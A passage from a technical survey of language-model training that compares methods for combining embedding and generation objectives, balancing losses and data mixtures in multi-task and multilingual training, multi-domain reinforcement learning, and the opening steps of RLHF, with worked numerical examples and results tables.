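|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | 45.5 | 60.7 |
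| Contrastive loss | 54.3 | 8.5 |
| GRACE | 56.6 | 61.1 |

After contrastive training, all four models scored zero on five tasks and about 50% on the sixth, which checks factual claims. One of the five tasks was MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test on which guessing would give 25%. The models had apparently stopped producing usable answers, so the scores don't measure how much knowledge they had lost. Even before this training, the Llama model scored only 14.7% on MMLU, which suggests that the grading depends heavily on the format of the answer.

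GRACE avoids this damage by having the model write a short explanation of a text before embedding it. The embedding is the average of the hidden states over the text and the explanation. Reinforcement learning then makes an explanation more likely if its embedding is closer to the matching query's embedding than those of other explanations of the same document. Training uses this similarity score to change what the model tends to write, but never adjusts the hidden states directly to improve the score.

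It is unclear how contrastive this method is. The published formulas penalize similarity to mismatched documents, but the penalties are the same for every explanation of a given document. Training uses only the difference between each explanation's reward and the average, so the penalties cancel out. Yet Sun and colleagues report that the weight on hard mismatches strongly affects the results, so their code may differ from the formulas. The contrastive baseline may also be weak, since the batch size was 64, compared with 16,384 in the first stage of Nomic Embed v2.

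GRACE is also expensive to use. With explanations of 256 tokens, indexing a million documents requires the model to write 256 million tokens.

In *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* (2024), Muennighoff, Su and colleagues trained GritLM, a model with 7 billion parameters, on both losses together. It uses the same parameters for both tasks, with attention in both directions when it embeds a text and causal attention when it generates one. They report that it matched models trained on only one of the two objectives.

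ULME keeps causal attention throughout. It inserts four learned tokens, called slots, between a question and its answer. Three losses then train the model together:

- **A contrastive loss** pulls the state of the first slot towards the embedding of a matching document.
- **A next-token loss** trains the model to write the answer. The answer's tokens can use the slots, so this loss also affects the slots' states.
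- **A predictive loss** pulls the state of the last slot towards the average of the answer's states and away from those of other answers. It treats the answer's states as a fixed target, so it cannot improve its score by distorting them.

For Qwen3-8B, the embedding score was 66.0, compared with 56.8 for LLM2Vec and 61.9 for its 2026 successor, LLM2Vec-Gen. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to the training objective, but they copied the two baseline scores from another paper instead of retraining those models on their own data, so other differences may contribute.

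They measured writing on general-knowledge questions (MMLU), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and 164 programming problems (HumanEval):

| Version of Qwen3-8B | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 74.8 | 91.2 | 71.3 |
| Further next-token training only | 75.1 | 78.6 | 67.7 |
| ULME | 75.1 | 89.5 | 72.6 |

ULME stayed close to the original model. Its advantage over the model trained only on next-token prediction is less convincing. The appendix lists eight generation examples per device at each step for ULME and one for the other model, although it also describes their shared settings as identical. Smaller batches could explain some of the other model's drop in scores. On HumanEval, ULME solved eight more problems than that model and two more than the original.

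The benchmarks also don't test some abilities that users want from a chat model. In informal checks, Liu and colleagues found that ULME was worse than the original model at multi-turn conversations, strictly formatted output and following some instructions. They attribute this to the narrow training data, which consisted of reasoning problems, so the embedding objective may not be the cause.

### Images and the masking rate

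In *Unifying Contrastive and Generative Objectives for Visual Understanding and Text-to-Image Generation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found a sharper conflict between the two objectives when working with images. Their model, DREAM, has an encoder that processes the visible parts of an image and a decoder that uses a caption to help fill in the rest. The contrastive loss compares the encoder's embedding with the caption's, so most of the image needs to be visible. But when the model is used to generate an image, it starts with none of the image, so the generation loss requires hiding most of it during training.

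The researchers kept the architecture, the amount of training and the loss weights fixed, and varied only how much of each image they hid. They evaluated the embeddings by training a linear classifier on them to recognise objects. They measured image quality by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images, for which lower is better.

| Training | Classification accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|
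| Contrastive only (CLIP) | 71.6% | – |
| Generation only (FLUID) | 48.1% | 4.53 |
| Both, heavy masking throughout | 4.6% | Failed to converge |
| Both, masking falls during training | 73.1% | 5.80 |
| Both, masking rises during training | 72.5% | 4.57 |

Heavy masking from the start ruined both embedding and generation, while increasing the masking gradually kept both close to the level of specialized models. In this experiment, the same two losses with the same weights conflicted severely or hardly at all, depending on the masking schedule.

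The schedule matters even though both versions finish training with the same distribution of masking rates. The successful version uses that distribution only for the last 13 of 49 epochs (passes through the data), whereas the failed version uses it throughout. The distribution is wide enough to leave some images mostly visible. With a narrower distribution, classification accuracy started to fall once the masking rate had stopped rising.

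Switching abruptly to heavy masking also failed. When the researchers did this after up to 36 epochs of contrastive training, classification accuracy fell below 10%, even when they kept the contrastive loss. Li and colleagues conclude that heavy masking must still leave useful images for the contrastive loss. The successful schedule suggests that the model also needs time to adapt.

The generation loss can improve the embeddings. Removing it while keeping the rising masking rate lowered classification accuracy from 72.5% to 70.8%. A slightly different version of DREAM also scored higher than CLIP at labelling the parts of a scene (36.8 versus 34.9). Filling in missing parts of an image may train the encoder to represent where things are, which matching whole images to captions doesn't require.

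The benefit to generation is less clear. DREAM can start nine versions of an image, compare them with the caption after an eighth of the steps, and finish only the one that matches best. This improves FID from 4.57 to 4.25, which beats the generation-only model's 4.53, but it uses twice as much computation. Using the same computation to run more steps on a single image gives 4.34, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on the embeddings. On MS-COCO, which the models had not trained on, DREAM's FID remained worse than the generation-only model's, at 10.4 compared with 9.62.

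### A joint test that lowered embedding scores

In *Think Then Embed*, Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2025) got a worse result when they added a generation loss to contrastive training. They trained Qwen2-VL, a 2-billion-parameter model that takes images and text as input, to write out its reasoning about a query and then embed the query. The total loss was the next-token loss plus λ times the contrastive loss.

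| Training | Average embedding score (MMEB, 36 tasks) |
|---|---|
| Contrastive only | 58.9 |
| Both losses, λ = 1 | 52.3 |
| Both losses, λ = 10 | 54.7 |
| Both losses, λ = 100 | 56.2 |

Cui and colleagues suggest that the two losses may pull the parameters in conflicting directions, or that the final layer may be too specialised in predicting tokens to produce good embeddings. They did not test these explanations directly. They also gave no generation scores for the jointly trained models, so the table shows only the drop in embedding quality.

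Embedding a text together with written reasoning worked well when a separate model wrote the reasoning. The embedding score was 68.7 when a second copy of the 2-billion-parameter model was trained to write it. The failure therefore came from training one set of parameters on both losses.

### Testing the explanations

Causal attention does not explain the disagreement. ULME uses it throughout and does well at both embedding and generation, and GRACE improves embeddings without changing the attention pattern. GritLM's switch between two attention patterns may still help, but a model can do both tasks without it.

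The masking rate explains most of the conflict in DREAM, but it cannot explain the result in *Think Then Embed*, where the model received the whole input under both losses.

In Cui and colleagues' experiment, increasing the weight on the contrastive loss a hundredfold recovered 3.9 of the 6.6 points lost. A large enough weight should recover nearly all of them, because the generation loss would then hardly affect training, but the model might also stop learning to write. Changing the weight can therefore shift the balance between embedding and generation without removing the trade-off. Equal weights don't always cause a large drop in performance, as ULME showed with its contrastive and next-token losses. Another approach is to adjust conflicting gradients during training.

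For text, the explanation with the most support is **where the embedding comes from**. Liu and colleagues trained a version of ULME without slots that took the embedding from the last token of the question. On ten embedding tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 58.6, compared with 62.4 with one slot and 63.8 with four. MMLU also rose from 74.5 without slots to 76.5 with four. Adding positions that do not have to predict a word therefore helped both abilities. The joint test by Cui and colleagues took the embedding from the second-to-last token, which also had to predict the last one.

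Other results from *Think Then Embed* support this. The researchers trained the model to write reasoning, then froze its parameters, which kept its writing from deteriorating, and trained a separate component to turn its hidden states into embeddings. Simple components attached to the final layer scored between 44.4 and 49.3. A copy of the last eight layers, taking input from an earlier layer, scored 68.8, about the same as a separately trained embedding model. The frozen model's earlier states therefore contained enough information for good embeddings.

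The improvement may not come from the earlier layer alone, because a copy of eight layers can also learn much more than a simple component. Sun and colleagues found little difference between averaging the states of the last layer and averaging those of the layer before it, although comparing adjacent layers is a weak test. The number of parameters devoted to embedding may matter more than the exact layer.

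ULME's tests of its three losses help to separate the effects on each ability. These results are also for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Losses used | Embedding score (10 tasks) | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 63.8 | 76.5 | 90.0 |
| Contrastive and next-token | 60.2 | 76.4 | 89.9 |
| Contrastive and predictive | 61.0 | 61.8 | 74.2 |
| Next-token and predictive | 31.2 | 76.6 | 90.1 |

Adding the contrastive loss to the other two losses doubled the embedding score and lowered each generation score by only 0.1 points. So the collapse that Sun and colleagues saw after contrastive training probably happened because nothing in their training preserved the model's ability to write. Adding the next-token loss to the other two raised the embedding score by 2.8 points, perhaps because it kept the answer's states informative enough to serve as a target.

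The table has no row for the contrastive loss alone, the baseline that Cui and colleagues used. The version with only the contrastive and next-token losses scored 60.2, but without that baseline we can't tell whether the next-token loss lowered the embedding score. The predictive loss might be making up for damage of the kind seen in *Think Then Embed*.

Embedding and generation require different things from a hidden state, and a model that uses the same state for both can get worse at either. But ULME and DREAM show that one model can come close to specialists at both when the training gives each loss suitable inputs and, for text, a separate place to read the embedding. Most of the trade-off in these experiments therefore seems to come from how the researchers combined the objectives. The evidence for text comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters. A direct test of this explanation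 would add ULME's slots to the training that failed in *Think Then Embed* and change nothing else.

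## Multi-task training: balancing several losses in one model

A model that both embeds and writes is one case of multi-task training. The usual objective is a weighted sum of the losses, which Agiza, Shaffee and colleagues (2026), in *CRLoMTL*, write as

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,L_t(\theta)$$

Here $L_t$ is the loss on task *t* and $w_t$ is its weight, which developers usually fix before training.

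The loss weights matter when no single parameter setting minimizes every task's loss. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, with a loss of θ² on task A and (θ − 1)² on task B. With equal weights, the weighted sum is lowest at θ = 0.5, where each task has a loss of 0.25. With weights of 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, it is lowest at θ = 0.8, where the losses are 0.64 and 0.04. Every value from 0 to 1 is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other value lowers one loss without raising the other. The set of these compromises is called the Pareto front.

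A larger model may avoid the trade-off between losses. If this model had a separate parameter for each task, both losses could reach zero with any loss weights. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) makes the same argument about neural networks that are wide enough: their Pareto front shrinks to a single point, and any choice of loss weights leads to it.

### Shared parameters and negative transfer

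Caruana set out the classic case for sharing in *Multitask Learning* (1997). A related task gives a network extra evidence about which features of its input are useful. One of his examples was predicting which pneumonia patients were at high risk. His training records included laboratory results, but a hospital needs the prediction before those results arrive, so the network could not use them as inputs. Caruana instead trained the network to predict the results as additional outputs. This improved its predictions of risk, because features that help predict a patient's test results also carry information about how ill the patient is.

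Sharing can also make a model worse at a task, which is called negative transfer. Kang (2025), in *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*, measured both effects in one network. The data contained 52,388 measurements of electrical resistivity, 800 of hardness, and 840 alloys labelled by whether they form a glass. Compared with separate networks, the joint network explained less of the variation in resistivity (R² fell from 0.897 to 0.844) and much less of the variation in hardness (0.832 to 0.694). But it correctly identified 72% of the glass-forming alloys, up from 62%. The hardness result is less certain than the resistivity result because the hardness test used only 120 alloys.

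### Gradients that conflict

Gradient conflict is the most studied explanation for negative transfer. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines two gradients as conflicting when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, which makes their dot product negative.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradient is (4, 0) for task A and (−1, 1) for task B. The gradients conflict because their dot product, −4, is negative. Ordinary training adds them to get (3, 1) and takes a small step in the opposite direction. Each task's loss falls by about the step size times the dot product of its gradient with this sum. With a step size of 0.01, A's loss falls by about 0.12, but B's rises by about 0.02.

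Yu and colleagues' method, PCGrad (short for "projecting conflicting gradients"), removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

$$g_A' = g_A-\frac{g_A\cdot g_B}{\lVert g_B\rVert^2}\,g_B,\qquad g_B' = g_B-\frac{g_A\cdot g_B}{\lVert g_A\rVert^2}\,g_A$$

In the example, A's gradient becomes (4, 0) + 2 × (−1, 1) = (2, 2), and B's becomes (−1, 1) + ¼ × (4, 0) = (0, 1). Their sum is (2, 3), which improves both tasks:

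| Update | Direction | Change in A's loss | Change in B's loss | Change in total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of gradients | (3, 1) | −0.12 | +0.02 | −0.10 |
| PCGrad | (2, 3) | −0.08 | −0.01 | −0.09 |

The total loss falls slightly less with PCGrad than with the plain sum of the gradients. For a very small step, no direction lowers the total faster than that sum, so conflict alone does not slow training on the total. Yu and colleagues accept this but argue that conflict becomes harmful when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply. A step then improves the dominant task less than its gradient predicts and harms the other task more.

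Suppose the total loss in the example is curved, with its slope changing ten times as fast along the first parameter as along the second (curvatures of 10 and 1). With a step size of 0.01, the plain sum still lowers the total more than PCGrad does, by 0.095 compared with 0.088. With a step size of 0.1, PCGrad lowers it more, by 0.655 compared with 0.545, because it moves less in the sharply curved direction.

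Yu and colleagues report large gains in practice, including more than 30 percentage points in multi-task reinforcement learning. But PCGrad has some theoretical weaknesses. With more than two tasks, removing a conflict with one task can create a conflict with another, and *Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning* (2025) points out that the final update may still harm some of them. The result then also depends on the order of the projections, which PCGrad chooses at random. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, which makes its behavior hard to analyse.

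PCGrad can also stop too early. In the model with one parameter, the gradients at θ = 0.8 are 1.6 for A and −0.4 for B. Because they point in exactly opposite directions, the projections reduce both to zero and training stops, even though the unweighted sum of the losses is lowest at θ = 0.5. The result is the same compromise that fixed weights of 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B would give, but only because training happened to reach that point. Yu and colleagues think gradients are unlikely to be exactly opposed in a real network, where each batch of data gives a slightly different gradient.

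Other methods choose a different compromise at each step. MGDA takes the shortest weighted average of the gradients, as *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) explains. For the gradients (4, 0) and (−1, 1), the weights are about 0.23 and 0.77. The average is about (0.15, 0.77), which improves both tasks at the same rate.

### Losses of unequal size

GradNorm and uncertainty weighting address the problem of one task dominating training, which can happen even when the tasks' gradients don't conflict. For example, networks trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, often learn both to label the parts of a photograph and to estimate distances. The labelling loss is about ten times as large as the distance loss, partly because the two use different units, so labelling can dominate if both losses have equal weight.

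Kendall, Gal and Cipolla proposed uncertainty weighting in 2018. It learns a number σ for each task, which stands for the noise in that task's data. For tasks with a squared-error loss, the objective is

$$\sum_t\left(\frac{L_t}{2\sigma_t^2}+\ln\sigma_t\right)$$

A larger σ reduces the weight on a task, and the logarithm stops σ from growing without limit. For a given loss L, the expression is lowest when σ² equals L, which gives the task a weight of 1/(2*L). If the losses are 1 and 0.1, the weights are 0.5 and 5, and each task contributes 0.5 to the weighted sum. Halving either loss then improves the objective by the same amount, regardless of the units of the losses.

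GradNorm, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, adjusts the loss weights so that the tasks' gradients have similar lengths, with longer gradients for tasks whose losses have fallen more slowly since the start of training.

Although neither method uses the angle between gradients, making their lengths equal can prevent some of the harm from conflict. Scaled to a length of 2, the two gradients in the example become (2, 0) and (−1.41, 1.41). Their sum is (0.59, 1.41), which improves both tasks. With two tasks, a small enough step along the sum of equal-length gradients always improves both, unless the gradients are exactly opposed. Conflict and unequal size are therefore separate problems, and they do the most harm when they occur together.

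A task's loss doesn't show how much users care about the task, so even after balancing the sizes of the losses, the developer still has to decide how much weight to give each one. A hospital may want a model to do well on a rare disease even if this makes it worse at a common one.

### The challenge from fixed weights

Two studies from 2022 questioned whether specialised methods are better than a simple weighted sum. For *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues gave every loss a weight of 1 and added standard techniques against overfitting, such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They compared this with PCGrad, MGDA and several other methods on three image datasets and on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot tasks.

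No method consistently beat the plain sum. On CelebA, where a model judges 40 attributes of a face, PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum per pass through the data, because it calculates a separate gradient for each attribute. On 50 robot tasks, the plain sum took about 15 hours and PCGrad took more than a week. PCGrad's average score was slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. Kurin and colleagues think the plain sum did badly on the robot tasks in earlier work because researchers had not put the rewards on a common scale.

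The specialised methods may work partly by reducing overfitting. On CelebA, with no other safeguard against overfitting, training on the plain sum of the losses overfitted sooner than the specialised methods, but stopping early was enough to match them. GradDrop randomly drops parts of the gradients to reduce conflicts between their signs. A version that ignored the signs did about as well, which suggests that the benefit did not come from resolving those conflicts.

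Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tuned fixed loss weights instead. They trained models to translate from English into French and a second language. For each language pair, they tried six learning rates and nine values for French's share of the training examples, from 10% to 90%, which made 54 models. This traced out the Pareto front that fixed weights could reach. PCGrad, MGDA, GradNorm and the other methods all reached this front on training loss, but none went beyond it. The weights these methods set during training mostly stayed almost constant, so they acted much like fixed weights.

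Calculating separate gradients for each task also slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. In roughly the same computing time per step, Xin and colleagues could train a network four times as deep using fixed loss weights. The deeper network performed better on both translation tasks, which none of the specialised methods had achieved.

They also found that the published comparisons were unreliable. MGDA's average error on CelebA ranged from 8.25% to 10.82% across papers, a wider gap than the usual difference between methods. The choice of learning rates to test affected the results six to seven times as much as random variation between runs. A researcher who tunes a new method more carefully than the baseline could therefore report a large improvement that doesn't exist.

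The two studies differ on how much the weights matter. Kurin and colleagues found that equal weights were enough on Cityscapes, even though the losses differed tenfold. Xin and colleagues found that most of the best models were trained with a weight below 0.2 on labelling. They acknowledge that searching for good weights takes a lot of compute, and their evidence covers only supervised learning. The case for fixed weights is strongest when a developer has enough compute for a search or already has a good estimate of the weights.

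### Replies to the challenge

If the losses are convex (bowl-shaped), some set of fixed weights reaches each compromise on the Pareto front, but neural network losses are not convex. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* proves that in linear networks with too little capacity, fixed weights can miss parts of the front, including compromises that balance the tasks well. Sufficiently wide networks don't have this problem.

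Later work on larger models mostly supports simple fixed weights. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) reports that memory use is the main obstacle for methods that need a separate gradient for each task, and builds on the finding that equal fixed weights often do as well. *AutoScale* (2025) chooses fixed weights using measures such as gradient conflict and differences in gradient size. The specialised methods may therefore be useful for diagnosis even if fixed weights are better for training.

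The alloy study is a counterexample. Its joint network weighted the resistivity loss by 1 and the hardness loss by 65 to correct for the unequal amounts of data, but it still did badly on hardness. With PCGrad, R² for hardness rose to 0.855, slightly above the separate network's 0.832. But PCGrad only changes gradients that are more than 90 degrees apart, and Kang reports angles of 66 to 75 degrees. Either the gradients conflicted at individual steps and the reported angles don't show it, or PCGrad helped in some other way, perhaps by reducing overfitting to the 560 hardness training examples.

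### When conflict causes harm

Conflict varies greatly between tasks. In *TRINITY* (2026), a model that selects video highlights had conflicting gradients early in training, but the similarity between gradients soon settled near zero. Adding a method to reduce conflict barely changed this. *FISHER* (2026) reports frequent conflict throughout training between recognising aquatic species and marking out the parts of an image. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) describes multi-task learning as only weakly conflicting, because whether conflict occurs depends on the data and the course of training.

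Some conflict is unavoidable at a good compromise. When the weighted sum of two losses reaches its minimum, the weighted gradients cancel out, so they point in opposite directions unless both are zero. In the model with one parameter, this happens at θ = 0.5. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found this pattern in simulated tasks, where conflict rose sharply once training reached the Pareto front. Conflict late in training can therefore mean that no small change to the model would improve both tasks.

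Conflict between tasks during training also does not reliably predict performance on new data. *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (2024) found that conflict slows the reduction of the training loss but does not by itself explain whether joint training helps or harms a task. In *Resolving Token-Space Gradient Conflicts*, Jeong and Yoon (2025) report that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, overfit when each task was given its own copy of the most conflicted layers. Separate copies reduce conflict, but they also remove the pressure to find features that work across tasks. Jeong and Yoon got better results by keeping the layers shared and adding small adjustments for each task.

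Zhang and Cheng question how researchers measure conflict between tasks in their 2026 preprint, *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*. They compared the similarity of two tasks' gradients with the correlation between the properties the tasks predict. On a dataset of drug side effects where every compound had a label for every task, the two measures agreed closely (a correlation of 0.94). They then split the compounds so that the tasks shared fewer of them. Below about 30% overlap, the agreement was indistinguishable from noise, and above 40% it was reliable. In their experiments, tasks with similar gradients gained 2.3% on average from joint training, while those with dissimilar gradients lost 1.8%.

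The evidence for the threshold comes from small models of molecules, and the theoretical claim seems too strong. Zhang and Cheng argue that gradients carry no information about how tasks are related if the tasks share no examples. Yet if you split one dataset in half at random and treat the halves as two tasks, their gradients will usually be similar, at least early in training. If the threshold held generally, we could learn little from gradient conflict about most mixtures of language tasks, which rarely share examples.

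Capacity may explain more than the angle between gradients. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations*, trained small networks on pairs of tasks, using two tasks of type A and two of type B, and varied the number of neurons in the shared layer. The table shows average training accuracy for the easiest and hardest pairs:

| Shared neurons | Easiest pair (A, B) | Hardest pair (A, B) |
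|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100%, 100% | 76%, 76% |
| 3 | 100%, 100% | 88%, 86% |
| 4 | 100%, 100% | 98%, 98% |
| 7 or more | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

A network with three neurons could learn either task of the hardest pair alongside an easier task, but often could not learn the two together. With seven neurons, the two tasks no longer competed. Wu and colleagues report similar transitions in language models, where dissimilar tasks compete more than similar ones. The effect of network size also helps to explain why a deeper network improved translation in Xin and colleagues' study when better handling of the gradients did not.

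### Sampling as weighting

Language models rarely need a separate loss for each task. Translation, summarisation and question answering can all be written as text, so the next-token loss applies to each of them. The developer balances the tasks by choosing how often each appears in training. Xin and colleagues show that this has the same effect, on average, as weighting the losses. If 30% of the examples come from one task, that task's average loss gets a weight of 0.3.

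A common rule gives task *i*, with $n_i$ examples, the share

$$p_i=\frac{n_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j n_j^{\alpha}}$$

With α = 1, tasks are sampled in proportion to the size of their datasets, and with α = 0, all tasks are sampled equally often. Many papers instead use the sampling temperature, 1/α. This temperature is unrelated to the one in the contrastive loss.

Suppose one task has 1,000,000 examples and another has 10,000, and training uses 1,010,000 examples in total:

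| Sampling | Exponent α | Shares | Passes through the large dataset | Passes through the small dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1 | 99:1 | 1 | 1 |
| Square root | 0.5 | 91:9 | 0.92 | 9.2 |
| Exponent of 0.3 | 0.3 | 80:20 | 0.81 | 20 |
| Equal | 0 | 50:50 | 0.5 | 50 |

With proportional sampling, the small task has only 1% of the weight. If the tasks compete for capacity, training will reduce the large task's loss slightly even when this leaves a large loss on the small task. With equal sampling, the model trains on each small-task example about 50 times and may memorise the examples instead of learning the task. It also never trains on half of the large dataset.

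Xin and colleagues' translation models show both problems. The training data had 40.9 million examples for French and 0.6 million for Romanian, so proportional sampling would make Romanian only 1.5% of the training examples. A mixture of about 30% Romanian and 70% French gave better results on new text in both languages than any other mixture the researchers tried. This corresponds to an exponent of about 0.2, or a temperature of 5. The specialised methods settled on nearly equal weights, which did significantly worse on new text because the model overfitted to Romanian.

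No single exponent works for every run, because the number of repetitions depends on the length of training. In a run ten times as long, square-root sampling would repeat the small dataset 92 times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that up to about four passes through the same text are nearly as good as new text, but further repetition helps less and less. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) samples languages as evenly as possible but limits how often any text can repeat. With a limit of four passes, the small task in the example would get 40,000 examples, or about 4% of the total.

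### Instruction tuning on many tasks

Instruction tuning began as an experiment in this kind of multi-task training. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google rewrote more than 60 language datasets as instructions, such as a request to translate a sentence or judge a review, and trained a 137-billion-parameter model on them. To test whether the model had learned to follow instructions in general, they left out all datasets of one type, trained on the rest, and tested it on the missing type.

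The resulting model, FLAN, did better than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model saw examples in the prompt. The researchers counted at most 3,000 examples from each dataset when setting its share. In the example above, this rule would give the two tasks equal shares.

The benefit depended on model size. In models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, the same training worsened performance on new types of task. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the training tasks used up the small models' capacity, which is another form of negative transfer.

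*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, by Sanh, Webson and colleagues, introduced T0 the same year and shows that small size alone is not the cause. T0 has 11 billion parameters and matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 new datasets, and even a version with 3 billion parameters improved. T0 started from a model with a different architecture and pretraining objective from FLAN's, and its training used more varied wordings for each task. Any of these differences could explain why smaller models benefited. FLAN and T0 are far behind current models, but training on a broad mixture of instructions is still a standard part of post-training.

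### Competition between languages

A multilingual model can treat each language as a task. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) kept a model's size fixed and increased the number of languages from 7 to 100. At first, languages with little text benefited from related ones. Beyond about 15 languages, performance fell overall. Accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100. They called this the curse of multilinguality. A larger model reduced the decline, as the capacity explanation predicts.

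*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) uses scaling laws to estimate how much larger a model must be to handle more languages, based on 774 training runs with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters and data in more than 400 languages. To double the number of languages without making the model worse at the existing ones, it recommends 1.18 times as many parameters and 1.66 times as much data. Each language then has 83% as much text as before, so transfer between languages makes up for some of the missing data. Training computation grows roughly with parameters times data, so it nearly doubles.

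Such averages hide large differences between pairs of languages. *ATLAS* also measured how much training on one language helps or harms another, and found that languages with the same script or from the same family help each other most. An exponent based only on dataset size does not account for this. A developer might need fewer examples of a small language if the mixture already contains a close relative.

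### Choosing a data mixture

The same balancing problem arises in pretraining, where the "tasks" are sources of text such as web pages, books and code. Developers can't try many mixtures of these sources at full scale, so they use small models to choose one.

*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) weights data sources by a rough estimate of how much the model can still learn from each. It first trains a small reference model, then trains a second small model, giving more weight to sources on which the second model's loss is furthest above the reference model's. The loss alone would be a poor basis for the weights, because part of it is the entropy of the text, which training can't remove. The average weights over the second run become the mixture for the large model.

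The method used small models of 280 million parameters to choose a data mixture for a model with 8 billion. The larger model's average accuracy on question-answering tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than with the dataset's original mixture, and it matched the original mixture's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer training steps.

In *RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), researchers trained 512 models with only 1 million parameters each on different random data mixtures, then fitted a statistical model to predict the loss from the mixture. The mixture with the lowest predicted loss matched or beat DoReMi's and took about a tenth of the computation to find.

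Both methods assume that a good mixture for a small model is also good for a large one. This is doubtful because competition between tasks shrinks as capacity grows, and a longer run repeats small datasets more often. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (Shukor and colleagues, 2025) therefore predicts loss from the model's size and the amount of training data as well as the share of each source. The developer still has to choose which loss the mixture should minimise, because a mixture that is best for predicting encyclopedia pages may be poor for predicting code.

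### Reinforcement learning over several domains

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems can also cover several domains at once. Software might compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run a program against tests, and training makes the successful answers more likely.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning across six domains in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, using 92,000 problems with checkable answers. Models improved at mathematics, code and science even when the training problems came from other domains. They improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables only when trained on problems of the same kind. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, which contains much more text about mathematics, code and science. Training in another domain may help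 a model use what it already knows, but it can't replace practice on unfamiliar problems.

Another approach is to train on one domain after another. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company Nvidia, starts with RLHF and continues with instruction following, mathematics, code and software engineering. One reason to separate the domains is that checking a program takes much longer than checking a number, so mixing them slows training. The paper reports that later stages rarely lowered earlier scores and sometimes raised them, even though RLHF sometimes damages abilities a model already has. One possible reason the earlier abilities survive is that the model trains on its own answers, which changes it less than training on someone else's text would.

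Some systems combine reinforcement learning with a supervised loss. *GTA* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained models to classify text by writing a quick guess, some reasoning and a final answer. A next-token loss trains the guess, and a reward trains the reasoning and final answer. When the gradients of the two losses conflict, training drops the supervised loss for that step. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters recognised emotions with 91.4% accuracy with supervised training, 82.5% with reinforcement learning and 92.5% with both. For the two Qwen models tested, the combination beat supervised training by 0.2 to 1.1 points across four datasets. These comparisons test the whole method, so they don't show how much dropping the supervised loss during conflicts contributes.

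Adding up rewards can also discard information. *GTA* gives one point for the right format and one for the right answer. Training compares several answers to the same question by subtracting their average reward from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation. With two answers, rewards of 0 and 1 become −1 and 1, and so do rewards of 0 and 2. An answer that meets both goals is then reinforced no more than an answer that meets only one.

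*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adjusts each reward separately before adding them. The better answer then scores 1 in the first case and 2 in the second, before a final rescaling of the whole batch. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* describes a related problem that arises when an action helps one goal and harms another. If the effects are +2 and −2, they sum to zero, and the training signal is the same as if the action had affected neither goal.

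## RLHF: shifting a model towards answers people prefer

Software can check a sum or run a program, but it can't easily assess whether a poem is good or an explanation is clear. People can judge these things, and they usually find it much easier to pick the better of two poems than to write one. Lambert gives this as a reason for developing RLHF, which turns people's choices into a reward and trains the model to produce answers that score highly on it.

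In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used this method at OpenAI to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Their three-step procedure was standard for several years.

### From demonstrations to a reward model

The first step was instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 trained on about 13,000 prompts with the usual next-token loss. The loss on held-out answers got worse after one pass through the data, but Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 passes because people's ratings of the model's answers kept improving.

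In the second step, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt, for 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers gives 6 pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36. These comparisons train a reward model, which is a language model with a new final layer that gives each answer a single score. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

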